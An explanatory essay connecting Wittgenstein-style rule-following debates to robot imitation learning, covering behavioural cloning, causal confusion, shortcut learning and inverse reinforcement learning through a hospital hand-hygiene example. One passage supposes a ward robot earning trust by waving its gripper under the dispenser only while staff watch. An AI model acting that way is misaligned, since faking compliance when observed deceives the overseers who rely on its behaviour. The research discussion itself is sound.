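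Wright (1984) objected that the community is no better placed than the individual. Everyone who has ever lived has done only finitely many sums, and their combined answers fit plus and some quus-like function equally well. Boghossian and others add that the account relies on what it denies, since on this account it is appropriate to say "she means addition" only when her answers agree with other people's. That condition is itself a norm, and the sceptic can ask what makes it the one in force.

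Agreement also seems the wrong standard for the nurse. If every nurse on the ward dabbed her palms for five seconds, they would all agree and still spread germs. Agreement explains the In/Out rule much better, because what the hospital accepts does settle what counts as complying with it.

Wittgenstein denied that agreement decides what is true. He wrote that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in "form of life", not in opinions. His example is measuring, which would not exist as an activity unless people mostly got the same results. But agreeing that a table is two metres long does not make it that length.

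Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, tries to rebuild the social answer without Kripke's scepticism. He imagines creatures who are like people but don't yet follow rules. They come to notice a pattern in things, as an animal can through conditioning. They learn to treat the pattern as something they are all tracking because they act together, and since they also teach one another, they come to assume that when two of them disagree about a case, at least one must be wrong. Pettit acknowledges the philosopher Alexander Miller's charge that earlier versions of this story may have assumed the ability they were supposed to explain.

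### The child who says 42

Hannah Ginsborg's *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) describes a child who has learned to count by twos the way children learn to count by ones, from other people's examples and corrections. The child reaches 40 and says 42. If someone asks whether she should have said 43, she insists that 42 comes next, though she can't explain why and may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" Ginsborg takes the child at her word. On her account, the child regards 42 as the appropriate thing to say after the numbers she has just said, and she needn't have a rule in mind that makes it appropriate. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity.

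Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot that has learned to say "green". Suppose all the objects in its training were green, opaque and inedible. The parrot will still say "green" when it sees a translucent green cup or a green apple. Its training didn't teach it to ignore transparency. It does so because of an innate tendency, in effect an inductive bias. The child has such a tendency too, and Ginsborg says it fully explains why the child answers 42. But unlike the parrot, the child also takes her answer to be *right*.

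For Ginsborg, someone means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give sums and takes those answers to be appropriate in this primitive sense. This gives the theory of dispositions the "ought" it lacked. She also replies to Lewis, who said that adding means going on in the same way. If the child relied on a rule to do the same as before, the sceptic could say that by "same" the child meant "quame", which would make 43 the correct answer. On Ginsborg's account the child relies on no such rule, so the sceptic has no rule to reinterpret.

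Miller replies in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) that there is no reason to prefer this view to the position that meaning is a basic fact, which philosophers shouldn't try to explain in other terms. Another worry is that the child's approval extends no further than her dispositions. She has never considered numbers too long to write down, so her sense of what is appropriate doesn't cover them, and a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything she has ever approved of.

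### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

John McDowell thinks that most of these theories answer a question Wittgenstein had already rejected. In the second half of section 201, Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding. It arises because people give one interpretation after another, and each satisfies them until they think of the next. He concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp when they obey or break the rule in actual cases.

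McDowell argues that people must be able to understand some rules in a way that leads to action without an interpretation in between. If whatever is in someone's mind when she understands a rule, whether a formula or a mental picture, could guide her only once she interpreted it, that interpretation would need interpreting too, and she would never reach an action. Yet people do follow rules. Wittgenstein's example is a signpost. Walkers have learned to go by signposts, so they don't first have to interpret the arrow. Following a signpost also depends on there being a custom of using them. Without that custom, turning left at a piece of wood would not count as following a signpost, however often someone did it.

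Not everyone thinks this dissolves the problem. Boghossian argues that someone who follows a rule has to infer what it requires in each case, and inferring itself involves following rules, so the regress returns. Miller, drawing on McDowell, answers that a person with the right training applies the rule directly, with no extra inference. Critics can still ask what makes her direct application correct. McDowell replies that the demand for such an explanation is itself confused, but this will not satisfy anyone who didn't already suspect it was.

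In Wittgenstein's account of teaching, a teacher continues a pattern, the pupil copies her, and she encourages him or holds him back. An imagined critic objects that the pupil has to guess what she has in mind. Wittgenstein answers that she gives him every explanation she could give herself. A robot that only watches doesn't receive the encouragement or the holding back, because she addresses them to the pupil. But if Wittgenstein is right, the robot isn't missing a complete rule, because the teacher has no such rule in her head for her examples to hint at.

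### Writing the norm down

An engineer might respond by giving the robot an explicit model of the ward's norms. Suppose the model contains the rule "clean your gripper before touching a patient". The robot must then decide whether straightening a blanket counts as touching a patient. If the engineer adds a definition that covers blankets, the robot must decide whether a coat lying across the bed counts as a blanket. Each addition helps with the cases the engineer had in mind, but the robot must also decide how to apply it to other cases.

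Once a classifier labels the image "touching" or "not touching", the program continues without consulting anything further. Wittgenstein thought that people also reach a point where they have no more reasons to give and can only say, "This is simply what I do." The classifier's training explains why it labels images as it does, but to tell whether the labels are right, someone has to look at what ward staff count as touching. An explicit model is still useful because people can read it and argue about it, but adding one doesn't by itself end the regress.

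Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply Wittgenstein to machines. Their interpretation problem is that any rule or goal allows an unlimited number of interpretations, so an inventive machine may find one that is valid but unwelcome. They add that the danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world. Their best example is the "flying wedge" in American football, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade it, and the rules nowhere mentioned skill or flair, but the sport banned it because it was dangerous and dull. Badea and Artus conclude that people interpret rules in the light of values that lie outside the rules.

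The football example supports a weaker claim than the paper makes. Wittgenstein's pupil gets the rule wrong by everyone's standards except his own, whereas the footballers understood the rules correctly and found a loophole nobody had foreseen. That loophole would exist even if every rule had one indisputable meaning. The paper shows that a finite list of instructions is unlikely to exclude every unwelcome way of reaching a goal, but engineers have good reason to believe this without Wittgenstein's argument. The paper also credits Wittgenstein with finding that all rules need interpretation, though on McDowell's reading he was rejecting the assumption behind that idea.

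Badea and Artus propose putting explicit values into the machine's reasoning, ranking them, and letting people judge and adjust its behaviour. But "honesty" has to be applied to particular cases just as "do not lie" does, so the same regress arises for values. Badea and Artus partly anticipate this. They admit that any program has to start from symbols, and they propose "relational" values such as *being trusted*, which a machine can measure by asking people instead of consulting a definition. But a ward robot could earn trust by waving its gripper under the dispenser whenever staff were looking. Having people judge and adjust the machine's behaviour does more to solve the problem than listing values does, and it goes well beyond observation.

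### Correct behaviour without a norm

These arguments concern what makes a continuation correct. They don't show that a machine which learns from examples will behave incorrectly, because a learner can produce correct continuations without containing whatever makes them correct. Ginsborg's parrot, for example, is right about the apple, and on her account even the child's sense of what is appropriate plays no part in producing the answer 42. If the robot's inductive bias leads it to clean its gripper at room 57, it does the correct thing by the ward's standards, which the staff can supply.

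If these arguments ruled out learning intended behaviour from finitely many examples, they would rule it out for people too. Every nurse learned her job from finitely many examples and explanations, and a quus-like rule fits all of them. Most nurses still clean their hands at room 57, because they share natural ways of extending a rule and colleagues correct them when they slip. A robot could extend rules in the same ways without understanding anything, if its designers chose its architecture and training well. Experiments can test whether language models, for instance, extend rules as people do.

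The objection's conclusion, that the learner can't tell a correct performance from one that merely resembles it, is therefore ambiguous. A suitable bias might be enough for the learner to respond differently to the two. But to recognise that one of them is a mistake, it needs some standard besides its own tendencies, because a learner that treats whatever it is inclined to do as correct can't discover that it has gone wrong.

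The rules of Go define winning, which provides a standard for judging moves that is independent of how people have played. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned from millions of human moves and then played against itself. Lyre (2019) recounts in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* that its 37th move in the second game went against long-established Go wisdom and proved crucial to its victory. The move was an error if judged by its resemblance to the human games, but it counted as brilliant because the program was playing to win. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat AlphaGo 100 to 0, but its designers still gave it the rules. A robot that only watches nurses has no such independent standard, so it couldn't know whether a departure from their habits was an improvement or a mistake.

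Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, draw a more constructive lesson from Wittgenstein. They ask what brings people into agreement about how to follow rules, and propose that engineers control the same factors when they assemble training data or write fixed limits into a system. In support, they argue that techniques which already work fit the philosophy's recommendations. This is weak evidence, because engineers found those techniques without the philosophy, and a broad enough framework can fit most successes afterwards. A better test would be to derive a technique from the framework and see whether it outperforms one developed without it. Even so, their approach addresses the right problem for an engineer, who can try to make a machine follow rules as people do without first refuting Kripke.

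Rules as strange as quus are unlikely to be the engineer's main difficulty, because a learner with almost any sensible bias won't treat room 57 as special. The agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level had learned an ordinary rule, but the wrong one. The In/Out rule and the WHO's five moments are just as ordinary, and shared human instincts don't favour either, so a new nurse who watched only from the corridor would be no better able than the robot to tell which was correct.

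## What does an agent learn when it copies actions directly?

Behavioural cloning starts from $n$ demonstrations, each a record of $T$ situations and the action the demonstrator took in each one, and looks for the policy that best reproduces those actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the simplest version, which picks from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies the one with the fewest mismatches:

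$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(s_t^i) \neq a_t^i\}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's and 0 when they match. Many engineers use the logarithmic loss instead, which sums $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. A demonstrator's action adds about 0.1 to this loss if the policy gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the policy gave it 0.01. Language models learn to predict the next word by minimising the same loss.

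Both versions measure agreement with the demonstrator, whether or not the demonstrator acted correctly. Suppose nurses on a busy ward press the lever on 60 entries out of 100, and nothing in the recordings distinguishes those entries from the other 40. The policy with the lowest logarithmic loss presses the lever 60% of the time. The policy with the fewest mismatches presses it every time. If the nurses had pressed it on only 40 entries, the policy with the fewest mismatches would never press it.

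Engineers usually test a cloned policy on recorded demonstrations that they kept out of training. A low error on these means that the policy predicts what nurses do in the situations nurses get into. But in use, the robot's own actions determine which situations it meets. Nurses stop within reach of the dispenser, so no recording shows what to do from half a metre too far away. If the robot stops there even once, it has caused a distribution shift, because neither the training nor the test covered that situation.

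### How do small errors add up?

Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, independent of earlier steps. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

How much this matters depends on whether the robot recovers from a slip. With a lower slip rate of 0.1% and a loss of one point for each step off course, a robot that recovers immediately loses 0.1 points on average over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. A robot that never recovers from its first slip loses about 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. Under the classic worst-case bound for cloning, a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ in the demonstrator's situations can likewise lose on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$ points over $T$ steps.

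Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner attempts the task with its current policy, and an expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached. The engineer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. This gives the learner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a human was the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

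DAgger's bound is of order $\varepsilon T$ if one wrong action does only limited harm when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a single slip can ruin the whole run, the bound returns to $\varepsilon T^2$. On the ward, DAgger would also require a nurse to follow the robot and tell it what she would have done at each step, so the robot would be learning from correction as well as observation.

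Foster and colleagues analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss and showed that it compares better with DAgger than the quadratic bound suggests. The agent's shortfall in points relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the task's length, $T$, when each step is worth up to one point, and doesn't grow with $T$ when the total at stake is fixed.

As a simplified case, suppose a candidate policy departs from the nurse's behaviour at some point in 5% of runs. The chance that none of 100 recorded runs exposes the difference is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, whether a run lasts ten steps or a thousand. Enough demonstrations therefore rule out policies that often go wrong anywhere in a run, and the length of a run matters only because it affects how much can be lost in that run.

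This result holds only if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's own, and the learner uses one shared rule throughout. If it learns a separate rule for each time step, the $T^2$ growth returns. For demonstrators who act partly at random, $T^2$ growth is unavoidable in the worst case when every step carries reward. The condition on candidate policies could easily fail on a ward, since no candidate policy can follow the WHO's five moments if the robot's record leaves out what the nurse last touched.

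Robots also have to choose from a continuous range of movements, where the guarantee can fail. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the physical system tends to settle by itself. Their proof uses two possible physical systems, each with its own expert, and demonstrations that don't show which system the learner is in. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise at least one of the systems. In a simulation of one such system, applying no control eventually did better than every trained policy.

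The result covers any method that learns only from the demonstrations and produces a simple policy of this kind. The researchers found ways around it, such as using demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations, or policies that commit to several actions at a time. If the system is unstable by itself, though, no method that uses demonstrations alone avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The demonstrations underdetermine the physics here, so a learner that knew how the system responds could in principle avoid the problem without knowing anything about norms. The result also describes a worst case, and when Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, its losses did not grow with the length of the task.

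### Which part of the scene prompts the action?

A cloned policy can also respond to the wrong part of what it sees. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this with two driving models. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it drives worse than the second, because the light is an effect of braking and comes on only after braking starts.

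The brake-light rule is wrong so rarely that its mistakes barely affect the average error. At 12 frames per second, a driver who brakes for three seconds produces 36 frames of braking, and the light might be off in only the first. A policy that copies the light gets that frame wrong, and that is when it needs to start braking if a pedestrian steps out. A ward robot could make the same mistake if the dispenser had a light that came on as the nurse pressed the lever. Alone at the door, the robot would see no light and would not press the lever.

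De Haan and colleagues created this problem deliberately by adding the demonstrator's previous action to what the policy sees. They used a car that has to climb a hill, a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and three Atari games in which a small number on the screen showed the previous action. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without this information. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never performed as well. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action was better at predicting held-out actions but scored fewer points.

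They cite evidence from a more realistic setting. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using the game's own navigation system as the demonstrator. One version of the policy also saw the path the car had just taken.

| | With path history | Without path history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
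| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

An intervention here means that the game's AI took over because the car was stuck or had not moved for 30 seconds, so the distances are not distances between crashes. Wang and colleagues give no unit for them. Metres would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the table, because 1.30 interventions per 100 metres is about one every 77 metres, although a different way of averaging might explain the discrepancy. The paper calls the prediction loss "perplexity", but the numbers must be cross-entropies (average logarithmic losses), since a perplexity can't be lower than 1.

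None of this affects the comparison between the two columns. The spreads are wide, especially for collisions, but the same pattern appeared in a second pair of policies, which saw the road with north always at the top. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting to the expert's data, and de Haan and colleagues attribute it to confusion between causes and effects. The driving results fit both explanations, but the experiments with the previous action support the second more directly.

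### Finding the cause by intervening

To find out which features influence the demonstrator, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of them. With $n$ features, there are $2^n$ subsets. During training, the network receives a random subset of the features and a list of which ones are included. It therefore contains a policy for every subset.

They then choose among these policies either by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, or by running the policies and favouring the subsets that earn the highest total reward. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, tens of trial runs brought performance close to that of policies that had never seen the previous action. Asking the expert partly worked on these two tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands to do as well on the hopping robot. On the Atari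 games, asking the expert failed, but trial runs still helped.

Both methods use information that the demonstrations do not contain. Watching a driver whose brake light always works does not show what the driver would do if the light came on by itself. To find out, someone has to switch the light on, ask the driver, or let the policy drive and score the result. This supports the fourth premise of the objection, that demonstrations do not supply the normative context, but only for a modest kind of missing context. The expert's answers tell the learner which action to take, and the learner can use them without understanding the reasons for that action.

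### Shortcuts in current robot policies

Robots still learn rules of this kind. In a task from *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm has to take a book from a shelf. It should pull the book out vertically if another book lies on top, and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background. When the researchers tested the policy against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. It succeeded 44% of the time.

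The researchers then ran the policy 25 times, graded each run as a success or a failure, and estimated how much each demonstration had contributed to the failures. Horizontal pulls against a white background contributed most. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), up from 11 of 25, though with so few trials the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The background stayed white throughout the test, so the result doesn't show how the new policy would do against other colours. A rival method, which looked for features that distinguished failed runs from successful ones, wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, Agia (2026) warns that the cloning loss does not always reflect how a policy performs in use.

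Larger models also take shortcuts. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three policies went to pick up a can of Coke. Both tasks were in the training data, but in visually different recordings from different laboratories.

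The researchers reproduced the problem with a real robot arm and π0, a model that had already trained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one camera position and demonstrations of another instruction filmed from a second position. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the arm carried out the first instruction. It succeeded in only 20% of tests that paired an instruction with the other instruction's camera position. These models receive instructions, which give them more information than a robot that only watches, but the camera position predicted the right action so reliably in training that the policy could ignore the words.

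*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in a simulated test. When the researchers swapped the camera views, an ordinary model never completed the task they asked for. Its shortcut score, which measures how often it did the task associated with the view instead, was 0.73. Their method raised the success rate to 58% and cut the shortcut score to 0.05.

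The remedy trains the system to represent two clips alike when they show the same stretch of behaviour with a different viewpoint, background or camera. In this way, the researchers tell the system which differences to ignore. Across changes of camera, lighting, background and image noise, their model succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for a model with the same architecture and training data but without the remedy. On unaltered scenes, the two models did about equally well, at 81.6% and 82.0%.

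### Learning from video without recorded actions

Cloning requires a record of the demonstrator's actions in a form the robot can execute, and video doesn't provide one. The nurse has two hands and the robot may have one gripper, so the robot has to work out which of its own movements correspond to hers. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. Pressing a lever has an obvious counterpart, but rubbing two palms together has none for a robot with a single gripper. It could wave the gripper in the air, which resembles the movement, or wipe it with disinfectant, which has a similar effect. Choosing between them requires knowing what the rubbing is for.

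An inverse dynamics model can recover actions from video by predicting the action that led from one frame to the next. Engineers train it on a small set of recordings with known actions, use it to label a much larger set of videos, and then train an agent to copy the labelled actions. This has worked well at scale in Minecraft.

A latent action model starts without any action labels. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, describe the usual design. An inverse model turns two successive frames $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ into a short code $z_t$. A forward model then tries to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code. The engineer trains both models together to minimise

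$$\lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one. The code has to summarise whatever changed between the frames. If only the agent moved, the code will mostly describe the agent's action. The engineer then clones the codes and uses a small number of labelled recordings to translate them into real actions.

On a ward, a colleague pushing a trolley past the nurse may change more of the picture than the nurse's hand does, and the code may then include the trolley's motion.

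Nikulin and colleagues tested this with four simulated bodies, adding video backgrounds, camera shake and colour changes. An established method called LAPO did worse than cloning the few labelled recordings. Their improved design doubled LAPO's performance but was only slightly better than cloning. They then used the same labels, which covered about 2.5% of the data, to help learn the codes rather than only to translate them afterwards. Performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 0.44 of what cloning achieved with every action labelled. Every method in the comparison had the same labels, so the improvement came from using them earlier.

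Transferring the codes between bodies was harder. When the researchers learned the codes from three of the bodies and applied them to the fourth, early labels helped again, but the result was no better than behaviour cloning from scratch on the fourth body's labelled recordings.

Later work explains the failure and qualifies the claim that labels are necessary. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved for a simplified model that minimising the difference between frames makes the codes capture irrelevant motion, and that action labels counteract this. *Segment to Focus* (2026) improved results about as much as action labels do, without using any labels while learning the codes. It used an existing image model to identify the agent's pixels and scored predictions only on those. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for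 Latent Action Modeling*, also recovered actions better by separating the agent's physical state from its surroundings, including on six sets of real robot videos.

Labels are therefore one of several ways to show a system whose motion matters. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists others, such as filming a scene from several angles or comparing what happens with and without an intervention. Training usually also uses real robot actions at some point. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes only from videos of people, but still trains the robot's policy on demonstrations with recorded robot actions.

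Even perfect codes would describe only how the nurse's arm moved, so the robot would still not know her purpose.

### Would more varied data solve these problems?

Many of these failures seem to result from narrow data, and adding the right kind of variety fixes some of them. Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object, filmed from both camera positions, to their real robot arm's training data. The success rate with swapped cameras rose from 20% to 75%, and the shortcut behaviour disappeared. The new recordings contained neither of the two tested pairings, but they helped because they showed that the same instruction applies from either position.

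Variety that lacks this overlap can make matters worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 in simulation but gave each task its own position, one model's success rate in unfamiliar combinations fell to zero. Their mathematics helps to explain this. They measure how far the camera position $v$ gives away the task $u$ on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For two equally large sets of recordings that share no positions or tasks, the measure is

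$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of tasks and positions within each set, in bits. With one task and one position per set, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions per set, each contributes 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and the measure falls to one third. But the camera position still shows which set a recording came from, and so which four of the eight tasks are possible. That clue disappears if both sets contain the same tasks and positions in the same proportions.

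Added data separates two rules only if it includes situations where they call for different actions. For example, vertical pulls against a white background separate "pull horizontally when the background is white" from "pull horizontally when nothing is on top". If two policies choose the same action in every recorded situation, they have the same cloning loss, and more recordings of situations where they agree won't change that. The learner's inductive bias then determines which policy it learns.

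Suppose the hospital films a thousand nurses on fifty wards, by day and night, but always at the door. The robot will probably stop relying on the colour of the walls. The footage still won't show whether staff follow the In/Out rule or the WHO's five moments, or, if the dispensers never run out, whether they are disinfecting their hands or performing a ritual. A camera by the bed or an empty dispenser would provide useful evidence, but someone has to think of the rival rules to know which situations to film. A hospital can't arrange some of those situations, such as a patient collapsing.

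Some failures depend on a condition that is the same in every demonstration. In another task from *CUPID*, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by lifting and repositioning it first. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, an invisible change that made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After the researchers used the failed runs to choose better training data, the success rate reached at least 84%. The original demonstrations included both methods but gave no reason to prefer lifting, which the researchers learned only from the robot's failures.

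Choosing what to vary also requires judging what matters. Engineers often alter recordings, for example by changing the background while keeping the same action label, so that the policy learns to ignore the background. An engineer who thought gloves were also irrelevant might add them to the nurse's hands in half of the images and keep the label "press the lever". The robot would then learn to put gel on gloves, although hand hygiene guidance requires staff to take them off first. The altered data would be more varied, and the policy could score perfectly on held-out images that the engineer had altered in the same way.

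## Can an agent recover the demonstrator's goal instead of copying the actions?

A robot that has cloned a nurse's lever presses won't look for a sink when the gel dispenser is empty, because nobody did so in its recordings. If it had her goal of entering with clean hands, it could plan a route to the sink without having seen anyone take it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover such goals. Goals should carry over to new circumstances better than actions do, because people often keep the same goal when they have to change how they reach it.

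As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cloning needs only the demonstrations. IRL, however, also needs a model of the environment or a chance to experiment in it, because the learner has to work out what behaviour each candidate reward would produce.

### Which rewards make this behaviour optimal?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. In the simplest version, the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state, and the nurse always takes the best action. The learner guesses a reward and computes $V^\pi(s)$, the discounted score she can expect from state $s$ if she keeps following her policy $\pi$. It then checks whether any other action $a$ would lead to better states on average. Her policy is optimal under the guessed reward if

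$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

for every state and action, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of reaching $s'$ by doing $a$ in $s$. In the derivation that Oh gives in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward for the current state cancels out, because the nurse receives it whatever she does next.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because both sides are then 0. It would pass whatever the nurse did, so it doesn't explain her behaviour. Any other constant reward has the same defect.

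The learner therefore needs a further reason to choose one reward over another. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes Ng and Russell's method as picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but it assumes that the nurse cares strongly about what she does, and she may not.

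### Allowing for imperfect choices

Real nurses sometimes skip the gel. If the learner assumed perfect choices, a single skipped press would count against every reward that favours pressing. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes instead that people choose better actions more often than worse ones:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \log \sum_{b} e^{Q(s',b)}$$

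Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of doing $a$ in state $s$, including later rewards. The logarithm replaces the value of the best next action because the person may not take that action. The policy gets its name because it maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the person spreads their choices across actions.

Economists reached the same formula by assuming instead that people always choose the best option but have momentary preferences that the analyst can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models predict identical behaviour when those hidden preferences follow a particular bell-like distribution, so no record of choices could show which is true.

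The learner then looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. With $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, it maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_R(a_t^i \mid s_t^i),$$

where $\pi_R$ is the policy that reward $R$ produces. Behavioural cloning can use the same logarithmic score, but it searches over policies directly. Suppose a nurse presses the lever on 88 entries out of 100 and walks straight in on the other 12. The logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, so the best-fitting reward makes pressing worth about 2 points more than walking in, counting everything that follows.

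Under this model, a demonstrator who sometimes errs reveals more than one who never does. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator always acts optimally, the reward functions that fit the behaviour can rank the other policies differently, except in trivially small environments. A nurse who never skipped the gel would show that pressing is best, but not how bad skipping would be. The 12 skipped presses let the agent estimate that, but the estimate depends on the model being right, and the nurse might have skipped the gel out of distraction rather than preference.

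### Potential shaping

Many different rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is called potential shaping. Over a whole run, the added terms come to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

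Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving an amount that depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Maximum-entropy behaviour also stays the same, because shaping shifts the value of every action in a state equally, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences between those values.

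For maximum-entropy demonstrators, potential shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in rewards that depend on states and actions. Kang credits this theorem to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for economic models in 2002, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who stated it for IRL in 2021. Two bounded rewards $R_1(s,a)$ and $R_2(s,a)$ produce the same policy if and only if some bounded potential satisfies

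$$R_2(s,a) - R_1(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every state and action. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, state the same result.

Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. A ward model with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 rewards to find. The nurse's policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 100 are the potentials, one for each state. More recordings cannot supply them, because the count already assumes that the learner knows her policy exactly.

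One of the rewards that fit is the logarithm of the policy. If the nurse presses with probability 0.88, the reward is $\log 0.88$, or about −0.13, for pressing and $\log 0.12$, or about −2.12, for walking in. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this reward reproduces her behaviour exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that IRL and cloning become the same problem if the learner may use such rewards. IRL can therefore return a copied policy in the form of a reward. Whether it finds anything more like a goal depends on which rewards the engineer allows.

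### The empty dispenser

A small version of the ward shows how this can go wrong. While the nurse stands at the door, the state records only whether her hands are clean. She can press the dispenser's lever, wait or enter. Pressing the lever cleans her hands if the dispenser works, and entering ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose her true reward, the hygiene reward, is 1 for entering with clean hands, −1 for entering with unclean hands and 0 for everything else. We get a second reward, the lever reward, by applying shaping with $\Phi = 1$ when her hands are clean at the door and 0 otherwise, and recording the usual result of each action as a reward for the action itself.

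| State and action | Hygiene reward | Lever reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unclean, press | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unclean, wait | 0 | 0 |
| Unclean, enter | −1 | −1 |
| Clean, press again or wait | 0 | −0.1 |
| Clean, enter | 1 | 0 |

While the dispenser works, an observer can't tell the hygiene reward from the lever reward by watching behaviour, because the best plan under both is to press once and then enter. That plan scores $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ under the hygiene reward and $0.9 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.9$ under the lever reward.

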